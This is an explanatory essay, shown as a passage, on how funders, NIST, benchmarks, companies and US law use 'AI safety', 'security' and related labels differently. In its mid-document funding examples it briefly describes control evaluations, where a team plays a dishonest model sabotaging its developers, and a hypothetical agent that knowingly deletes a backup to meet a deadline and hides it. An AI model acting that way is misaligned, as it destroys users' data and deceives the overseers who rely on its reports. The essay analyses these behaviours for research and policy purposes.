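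Open Philanthropy excluded incompetent failures because it expected them to become rarer as models become more capable. This rule makes sense for a funder that cares mostly about future systems and wants to fund work on problems that greater ability may not solve. A safety engineer would find it hard to accept, because an agent that sends one hospital patient's prescription to another does the same harm whether it made a mistake or had a plan. Open Philanthropy also preferred work on agents, because their actions over several steps show more clearly whether they are pursuing a goal.

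The preference for accidents creates a practical problem, because researchers need inputs that nobody designed to cause trouble. Open Philanthropy suggested going through records of real use and removing the attacks. Another suggestion was to look for inputs with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Automated attacks can produce nonsense strings with very high perplexity, but a jailbreak in fluent English may have low perplexity, so filtering by perplexity would remove some attacks and leave others in. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to compare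 definitions of a "natural" input.

Security researchers still had plenty to apply for. One example project was a set of harder harmful tasks for measuring how often attackers succeed. The jailbreak area was also one of five grouped under "adversarial machine learning", a name from security research. Another of the five was control evaluations, in which one team plays a dishonest model that tries to sabotage its developers, while a second team tries to use the model productively or catch it. Open Philanthropy noted that much of this work overlaps with defences against prompt injection. But the dishonest model usually has to complete its sabotage before anyone catches it, so the defenders' job is much easier than preventing every jailbreak.

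### Two funders with one word

Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy had supported a government programme that used "safety" more the way engineers do. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES, 2023) covered research on systems with machine-learning components, in fields including medicine, criminal justice and finance. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on systems in which "safety is ensured with high levels of confidence".

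Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the system as a whole, why it mattered and which assumptions about the environment it depended on. They also had to provide techniques for establishing how safe the system was, and a plan for validating those techniques. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on components, rationale, safety plan and validation. Larger projects, with budgets of $800,001 to $1.5 million, had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

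NSF ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks, which would have excluded at least some of what critics call safetywashing. NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, so Kolter's project on transferable attacks, which Schmidt Sciences funded as safety research, would probably not have qualified.

NSF's cybersecurity programme, SaTC, does the reverse, so the intent rule determined which of the two programmes a proposal belonged in. A group that wanted to study both snow and stickers on road signs would have had to choose one or write two proposals. NSF has since archived the SLES call.

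NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the programme and filed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". NSF presented the programme as a response to the use of AI in high-stakes settings. A power company worried about blackouts would have recognised its problem in NSF's description, but might not in Open Philanthropy's.

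The first awards were closer to the engineers' meaning of "safety". NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, most of them on robots, vehicles, power systems or ways of training a controller within safety limits. Only two were clearly about generative AI. A Harvard project studied its safety in the "near and long term", and a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois aimed to check and constrain what generative systems produce, partly to prevent discrimination and align them with human values.

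The titles of these projects can be misleading. The University of Virginia's project has "adversarial scenarios" in its title, although NSF had excluded work on adversaries. The scenarios are rare but realistic situations that might make a self-driving car fail. The researchers use them to find weaknesses in the car's software, not to defend it against attackers.

Open Philanthropy still had reason to help fund the NSF call. The call's list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is very close to what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025. The call also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of learned models and on detecting unexpected behaviour after deployment. The funders could agree on these methods without agreeing on which harms mattered most, but a group that won one of these grants could not assume that both would want the same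 follow-up project.

### NIST takes words out

Several of these labels have lost official support in NIST's consortium for AI research. NIST announced the consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Members sign a cooperative research agreement that sets out what they will contribute. In March 2025, WIRED reported that a revised agreement had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members.

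In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's title too. Unlike Schmidt Sciences, it explained the change, saying that the new name, "NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium", reflected expanded goals. The group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* connects the change to the Trump administration's wider shift on AI and to the earlier renaming of the US institute. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August.

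Safety researchers could still contribute to several of the six new task groups. One will draft standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements, and another will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security, which fits the national-security sense of "security".

The word "bias" still appears in the name of a fourth group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), which NIST will run with IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services. The group aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its listed problems are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Discrimination is not among them, so the name might mislead fairness researchers. The group lists misinformation even though the White House had told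 NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework.

The consortium's current call, which NIST last updated in October 2026, lists 11 areas of expertise. Security is the only one of the four labels that appears, in the phrase "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities". Other areas include explainability, governance, psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits) and methods of testing. A group that measures error rates for different populations could offer expertise in testing, and a responsible AI group could offer expertise in governance.

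It is hard to know how much such a group would lose by changing its description. NIST invites members to contribute expertise, data or models, but does not offer them grants in this call. It selects from complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis, so applicants may not have to compete over whose subject is most important. But members work on six tasks chosen by NIST, none of which is primarily about discrimination.

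### Do federal calls now say "Super Intelligence"?

The September 2026 order, Executive Order 14434, applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, except those whose wording comes from statutes. Giella quotes its definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers everything that American law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

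Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. They may soon change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

New federal calls have started to follow the order, but not consistently. On October 27 NSF invited "Supplemental Funding Requests to Support Super Intelligence (SI) Innovation". The money is for existing grant holders who help schoolchildren and teachers take part in a presidential competition, so it isn't a call for safety research. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science still have "AI" in their descriptions. NIST's call uses "Super Intelligence" in six of its areas of expertise, but the online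 form below them has a question about the applicant's "AI expertise".

NSF says it is still updating its communications. On its Super Intelligence page, the link for finding "funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". Applicants should therefore search for both terms, at least until agencies finish changing their pages.

The order could also cause misunderstandings about safety. Open Philanthropy, for example, contrasted "superintelligent" systems with "near-human-level" ones when it asked for new ideas about alignment. In a federal call, "super intelligence" could refer to a model that predicts electricity demand. A reviewer who receives a proposal on "the safety of super intelligence" might expect an argument about human extinction or a test plan for a power grid. The applicant can prevent this confusion by describing the system in the first paragraph.

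The order doesn't bind private funders or state governments. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. A California university group that applies for both state and federal funding could soon see calls for the same research under two names.

### One proposal under three calls

Suppose a university group wants to study an AI agent that manages a company's servers and, very rarely, deletes the only backup of a customer's files. The group could have proposed this to NSF in 2023, Open Philanthropy in 2025 or Schmidt Sciences in 2026. All three calls have closed, but they show how much of a proposal depends on the funder. The figures below are invented.

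The agent makes this error in one of every 10 million ordinary tasks. Testing it on a million such tasks would give the group about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Even with no failures, the group could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

Fortunately, the group has a clue. All the known failures happened when a disk was nearly full, a folder had the wrong label and a deadline was close. This combination occurs in one ordinary task in 100,000, and the agent then deletes the backup 1% of the time. The group can make the combination much more common in its tests and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling:

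estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢFᵢ

*n* is the number of tests. Fᵢ is 1 if test *i* ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is how often that kind of task occurs in ordinary use divided by how often it occurs in the tests. Suppose the group runs 10,000 tests and half of them contain the combination. It should see about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 10 million, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate.

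The method works well only if the group knows which combinations to look for. If a second, equally rare combination also causes failures, the tests will almost certainly miss it. The group therefore also wants to study the agent's activations, the numbers a neural network calculates while producing its answer, for signs that it came close to deleting a backup in tests where it didn't.

For NSF, the proposal would need clear assumptions about the environment, but no attacker and no claim about the agent's goals. NSF wanted the assumptions to be realistic but "appropriately pessimistic". The group might assume that the combination occurs in one task in 10,000, ten times as often as in the company's records, which raises the estimated failure rate to one in a million. NSF also wanted guarantees for the whole system. If an employee has to approve every deletion and catches nine out of ten bad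 ones, the system's failure rate falls back to one in 10 million. The group would have to test the employee's reviews as well, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

For Open Philanthropy, the group would probably have to study a different failure. One of the funder's favourite areas was using a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to measure by random sampling. But it was interested in "egregiously bad behavior", and an agent that misreads a folder's label has only made a mistake. The group could instead look for cases in which the agent recognises the only backup, deletes it anyway to meet the deadline and then hides what it did.

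Such cases would be rarer still. If they make up a tenth of the deletions, the original 10,000 tests would produce only about five, and the standard error would rise to about 45%. Because of the change of funder, the group would need 100,000 tests to get back to 14%. It would also need evidence that the agent recognised the backup. A log of deleted files can't provide that evidence, and obtaining it is a hard problem in interpretability.

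Open Philanthropy was also concerned about situations that are rare before deployment but common afterwards. The agent deletes a backup in 1% of tasks with the dangerous combination. If it moves to companies where that combination occurs in one task in 100, it will delete a backup in one task in 10,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. The group should therefore report the 1% rate as well as the overall rate.

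One question in the Schmidt Sciences agenda, under "tail risk and uncertainty quantification", is whether researchers can estimate the probability of serious failures that may never appear in a finite set of tests. The original deletions might qualify, because the agenda includes many kinds of failure relevant to safety. Under the first aim, though, the group would need to show whether the agent was pursuing an unintended goal or was confused.

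Schmidt Sciences warns that it often rejects proposals for evaluations without a credible argument that they are valid. The group would have to show that its estimates predict what happens later. It could start with failures that are common enough to count, predict their rates and run a million new tasks. A failure with a predicted rate of one in 10,000 should occur about 100 times. If it occurs 400 times, the method underestimated the rate by a factor of four, and the group has little reason to trust it on rarer failures. The proposal should also explain what researchers would learn from that result, since the funder wants applicants to plan for failure.

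The table shows what the group would change for each funder.

| | NSF, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Safe learning-enabled systems | Technical AI safety | Trustworthy AI |
| Threat model | No attacker; a rare combination of ordinary conditions | The agent knowingly breaks a rule and hides it | The agent behaves differently when conditions change |
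| Metric | Failure rate of the whole system, with an error bound | Probability of serious misbehaviour, estimated from activations | Accuracy of predicted failure rates on new tasks |
| Deliverable | A safety guarantee with stated assumptions and a validation plan | A method of estimation that might work on more capable models | An evaluation with evidence that its results predict behaviour in use |

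The group could use the same agent, simulated servers, formula and most of the same staff for all three versions, though the NSF version would benefit from a systems engineer and the Open Philanthropy version from someone who works on interpretability. To satisfy Schmidt Sciences, the group would need the test of its predictions, but it would not need to include the word "trustworthy" in its experiments.

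Adding an attacker would change the project much more. Someone who can fill the disk, relabel the folder and set the deadline can create a combination that otherwise occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Each attempt would have a 1% chance of success, so 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. SLES would have excluded a project on defending the agent from such an attacker, and SaTC would have been the natural NSF programme for it.

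## Errors that follow when the labels are swapped

A group that picks the wrong label for a proposal may lose only a grant, but policymakers, customers and prosecutors also rely on these labels. If they mistake one label for another, they can get the size of a field wrong, misjudge a product or leave a researcher without legal protection.

### Counting papers by keyword

One way to measure research on trustworthy AI is to count the papers that use its vocabulary. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) did this for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, and then checked what the words meant. The title refers to a character in the film *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another man understands his own favourite word.

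One study searched the titles and abstracts of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, nearly all from NIST's framework, including "safety", "security", "bias" and "privacy". It left out "valid" and "accurate" because almost every AI paper aims for valid results. At least one keyword appeared in 322,209 of the papers (14%).

For each keyword, they then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021. About half of the "safety" papers fitted NIST's definition. The rest were about using AI to make something else safer, such as "Detection Algorithm of Safety Helmet Wearing Based on Deep Learning". Fewer of the "security" papers fitted. About half applied AI to security problems, usually in computing, and another eight used the word only in passing, as when a paper on monitoring crops mentioned food security.

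Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense. It can mean the assumptions that let a model generalise from its data, or some of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Only about a third dealt with racial or gender bias or ways of reducing bias. The study's summary describes researchers as evenly split between the two meanings, but its figures are closer to two to one.

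Halving the "safety" count wouldn't correct it reliably, because highly cited papers may differ from the rest. Even if the 50 papers were a random sample, a result of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 36% to 64%.

Trends are even harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 AI papers mention safety in one year, and 500 of them are about the safety of AI. The next year there are 300 more AI papers that mention safety, all on helmets and factory accidents, and nothing else changes. The keyword count rises by 30%, and a minister could announce a boom in AI safety research even though the number of papers on it is still 500.

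Reading the papers is slower but more informative. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* covered 383 papers published up to November 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*. Two researchers can work through that many, but nobody can read the 322,209 papers in CSET's count. CSET's keywords covered much more than safety, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't imply a mistake.

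In *Trust Issues*, the same CSET researchers (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) later compared the papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found six terms that all five countries used: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Safety is not among them, perhaps partly because of how the researchers sorted the text, since they also describe Australia's principles as meant to ensure "safe, secure, and reliable" AI.

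Countries may use the same word for different requirements. Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States connect fairness with preventing discrimination. Canada's documents instead describe procedural fairness, which includes an impartial decision-maker, reasons for the decision and a right to be heard. If a research group equalised a model's error rates across ethnic groups, its work would be of some use to an American official who asked for "fair AI", but it might not address the Canadian requirement.

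Researchers and governments also emphasise different words. Accountability was one of the most common terms in the policy documents, but only 276 AI papers from 2021 mentioned it, compared with 14,812 that mentioned reliability.

Toney-Wails and colleagues think governments and researchers could bridge these differences. CSET is more worried in a post about the five countries, warning that the varying definitions could affect interoperability and technology sharing. Both views are reasonable, because diplomats can sign a declaration in favour of fairness without defining it, but an engineer certifying one product in two countries needs to know what each country will test.

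### Which word contains which

NIST treats safety and security as parts of trustworthiness. Companies have arranged the same words differently, sometimes within one document.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera. It first defines safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, such as bias and hallucination, and security as defending against adversaries. Trustworthiness combines the two with testing and auditing. In the next passage, safety becomes "the umbrella system property" and includes security. A few pages later, the paper uses the two terms interchangeably, because both kinds of failure can hurt the user.

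That reason is sound, because an agent that transfers money to a thief does the same damage whether a web page tricked it or it misread an invoice. But the mixture can confuse people who use the data. The team released 10,796 records of an AI research assistant at work, divided into a "security" part and a "safety" part. Both parts consist mostly of attacks, so the "safety" part is the wrong data for a researcher who wants to study accidents.

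Cisco, which makes networking equipment, uses security as the overall label. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) define AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their integrity and availability. Their definition also includes "ensuring AI accountability", which many people would call responsible AI. They define safety as helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values", which is close to the European list for trustworthy AI. They describe safety and security as complementary, but they call the whole scheme the "AI Security Framework", and its part on safety is a list of 25 categories of harmful content.

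Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to book appointments and asks the supplier for a "safety assessment". A supplier using NVIDIA's umbrella definition would test whether instructions hidden in a patient's email could take over the agent. One following Cisco's list might test whether the agent produces hateful or violent text. The hospital may mostly want to know how often the agent books the wrong patient. Both companies' definitions of safety cover that, but a test of harmful content wouldn't measure it.

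The hospital's mistake was to ask for the label without asking for a list of risks. Both teams list their risks in enough detail for an engineer to work from, and it is not an error to treat one concept as part of another.

### One score for two kinds of failure

People sometimes take a low average rate of harmful answers as evidence that a model resists attack, and a good result against attacks as evidence that it behaves well in everyday use. The table compares two invented models.

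| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to ordinary messages | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers to attacks | 40% | 2% |
| Overall rate when 1% of test messages are attacks | 0.41% | 0.52% |
| Overall rate when half of test messages are attacks | 20% | 1.3% |

Model A looks safer in the first mixed test and far worse in the second, though neither model has changed. Model B looks safer once attacks make up more than about 1.3% of the test. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's "overall harmful answer rate" unless the company also publishes the share of attacks in its test.

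The separate rates are much more useful. Given a million ordinary messages a day, Model A would produce 100 harmful answers and Model B would produce 5,000. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from Model A and an 18% chance from Model B. A school might sensibly choose Model A for a tutor that only its pupils can use, and a bank might choose Model B for an agent that reads email from strangers.

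A real model's scores can differ just as much between two kinds of misuse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models released in 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent to carry out a harmful task. In InjecAgent, a third party hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but the second-worst InjecAgent score, 0.32. GPT-4.1-nano had the best InjecAgent score, 0.94, but came 13th in AgentHarm with 0.42. A developer who picked a model by "the safety score" could end up with either one, depending on which benchmark the score came from.

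Even the 0.89 needs careful interpretation, because the AgentHarm score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and may have failed at some tasks it was willing to do. Lack of ability can't fully explain its score, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on a test of scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once per benchmark, so small differences mean little.

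A third benchmark, R-Judge, shows how a scoring formula can mislead. The model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly, recognising only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. As a monitor, it would raise so many false alarms that people would probably stop reading them.

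Wang and colleagues almost drew a wrong conclusion themselves from too few models. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when there is no consistent relationship. With seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64, which suggested that the two conflict. With 18 models, it was +0.02.

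### Safety scores that follow ability

Misread safety scores also make safetywashing easier, because a more capable model may score better without any safety research. To test how often this could happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined each model's results on 12 ability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. The score was a weighted sum, with weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking to see how closely the two matched.

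For chat models, the correlation with ability was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so these two safety tests were hard to distinguish from tests of ability. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, got worse as models became more capable (−66.8%). According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary, about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with ability. That half included tests that replay fixed attacks but not tests whose attacks adapt to the model.

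The choice of formula could matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, which is a useful safety property in, say, a medical assistant. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In an invented example, three models answer the same yes-or-no questions:

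- Model X is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.
- Model Y is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- Model Z is right 90% of the time but always claims 99%. Its score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.098.

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated and Z is overconfident, but Z gets a much better Brier score than Y because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better Brier score and call the result progress on safety.

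A safety engineer might not mind if a car is safer just because a larger model reads stop signs better. The objection in *Safetywashing* is mainly about research money. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, because problems that shrink need less of their help.

The correlations may also change. The summary notes that TruthfulQA followed ability less closely among weaker models, and predicts the same pattern for sycophancy. The percentages therefore describe models from 2024 and earlier, and need checking before they are applied to current ones.

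Later studies support the main warning but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models differently. Some may be bad tests, or their makers may have had different but legitimate ideas of, for example, bias. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

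Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2024 about the BBQ questions that contain enough information to be answered. Two years later, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported when they released a model. A reader could take a high score as evidence of fairness when the model may simply be good at reading comprehension.

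Other work in 2026 suggests that ability and safety are related but separate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at +0.71 with R-Judge balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, but at only +0.16 with success at recognising harmless records. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that improvements in ability and safety are only partly correlated. Greater ability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which knows far more than GPT-2 and could therefore produce dangerous weapon designs that GPT-2 could not.

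### Safety engineering's words without its limits

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its agreed limits on risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute and are mainly concerned with the military use of general-purpose models.

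Their example of good practice is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Because the limit is a specific number, engineers can design to it and critics can dispute it.

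A safety case argues that a system meets a limit, so the limit has to be set first. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework derives a "robustness target" from a safety case, which reverses the order and leaves the company to choose its own limit. They also criticise AI companies for proposing safety cases that claim a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" but don't define "catastrophe" or give a probability. Without these, a reviewer couldn't say what evidence would be enough.

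"Red-teaming" has changed meaning in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. An official who reads that a model "passed red-teaming" might wrongly conclude that somebody had tested the whole organisation's defences.

A jailbreak test result also can't be converted into an engineering safety rating. IEC 61508 includes safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency valve. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases in which it is needed. OpenAI's Astra model failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, so a salesperson could borrow the standard's authority by describing the model's refusals as "SIL 1". The label would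 be meaningless because the 8.5% comes from a collection of attacks rather than a defined use, no regulator has decided how much harm is acceptable, and attackers will repeat whatever works.

Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about the officials who approve military systems. Those officials know what a safety case means under defence standards and may assume an AI company means the same thing. Khlaaf and Myers West also think the newer meaning has damaged the word "safety". They quote JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" won't win the AI future, and reply that the reliable power plants he wants depend on safety engineering.

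The companies don't seem to have answered the paper directly. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all published frameworks with thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. The charge that AI has no thresholds at all would therefore be wrong.

The thresholds may still be of the wrong kind. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as give real help with a cyberattack. A risk threshold limits harm, for example by capping how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a certain amount of criminal damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, and Starr's limit was of this kind. But a company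 can test a capability in a laboratory, while it would have to estimate a change in the crime rate.

Governments haven't settled the matter either. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. This supports the complaint that companies are setting limits that public debate should have set. It also means that a company that wanted to adopt a limit set by society wouldn't find one.

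The criticism is strongest for a system with a definite use, such as software that helps to select military targets, because engineers can describe the setting and the possible harm, and officials can set a limit. It is weaker as a reason to ignore tests of dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West called many of those capabilities speculative in April 2025, but AISI's Zero Energy test has since demonstrated one of them. Such a result is important information for a government, even though it isn't a safety case.

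Some researchers would accept broader uses of the labels, within limits. *Risk of What* argues that AI safety should include non-physical harms but not systemic harms in their own right, because safety engineers' methods for identifying risks would not work for systemic harms. On this view, a new use of "safety" is acceptable if those methods still work for it.

### Which tests the law protects

Researchers who test other people's AI systems may have to bypass access controls or break a company's terms of use. American protections for this kind of work use the word "security", so people who study bias or misalignment have weaker protection.

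In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers must try to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to promote the "security or safety" of the type of system they tested. They may therefore use the results to promote safety, but the flaw they study must still be a security flaw.

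Research showing that a chatbot leaks other customers' files fits this definition well. A jailbreak probably fits too, if a prosecutor accepts that the model's refusals are a security measure. Testing whether a hiring model marks down women's applications, or whether an agent lies to finish a task, doesn't obviously involve a security flaw. The word "solely" could also cause trouble for a project that looks for both leaks and bias.

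This doesn't make tests for bias illegal. The policy matters only when a researcher's access might break the anti-hacking law, and typing questions into an ordinary account may not come close to breaking it. The policy also protects security researchers less than its publicity suggested. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy has no effect on civil liability, so a company can still sue.

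A second law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. It already had one for security research when AI researchers asked, in the 2024 round, for another for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, were among the speakers at the hearing (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024).

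The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. Suzy Wilson, an official, explained that the decision did not judge the value of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, accepted that trustworthiness was important. But Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her view that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than the ban on bypassing locks. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't reopen a researcher's account after a company had closed it. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

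The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, disagreed and would have supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. In its letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA (2024) complained more generally of software vendors "resisting research that could uncover product flaws or vulnerabilities". But the office recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence shows that the legal conditions are met (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

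Copyright Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Activities in 2024* reports that the office renewed every existing exemption that had a renewal petition. Security researchers therefore kept their protection, but trustworthiness researchers didn't gain any. The next decision is due in 2027 on the usual timetable.

Perlmutter's argument about platforms would also apply to much security research on online chatbots, so the label alone probably didn't decide the case. Calling a bias study "security research" is unlikely to help, because both protections depend on what the researcher does.

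Companies draw a similar line in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, which are rarely single fixable bugs, and directed reports of them to a separate form. In August 2024 Anthropic announced a separate bounty, initially by invitation, of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. This bounty covered one kind of safety finding, but a kind that involves an attacker.

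Bounty rules often include a promise not to sue people who follow them, so a programme's scope can affect legal risk as well as payment. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives worse legal advice to people with certain surnames may get neither the payment nor the promise. A university group that plans to test a live system for bias or misalignment would do well to first get written permission that names those tests.

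## Whether one label should cover all the work

Using a single label for all the work would prevent confusion between labels. Andrew Ng would choose "responsible AI". The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini prefer "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?* they argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This definition covers both a hiring model that marks down women's applications and a superintelligent system that escapes human control, so adopting it would formalize much of what Fearnley and Habli call concept creep.

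Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with the definition if asked, but say the field often works as though it were false. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Research on bias or privacy fits the first part of that description, but people in the field often treat it as marginal.

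### What a definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from what a definition of AI safety should achieve, rather than from how people use the words. They think it should explain why typical safety projects belong to one field, and help to reduce harm from AI. They think a definition affects harm only indirectly. The boundaries of a field affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult, and these can affect how much harm AI does.

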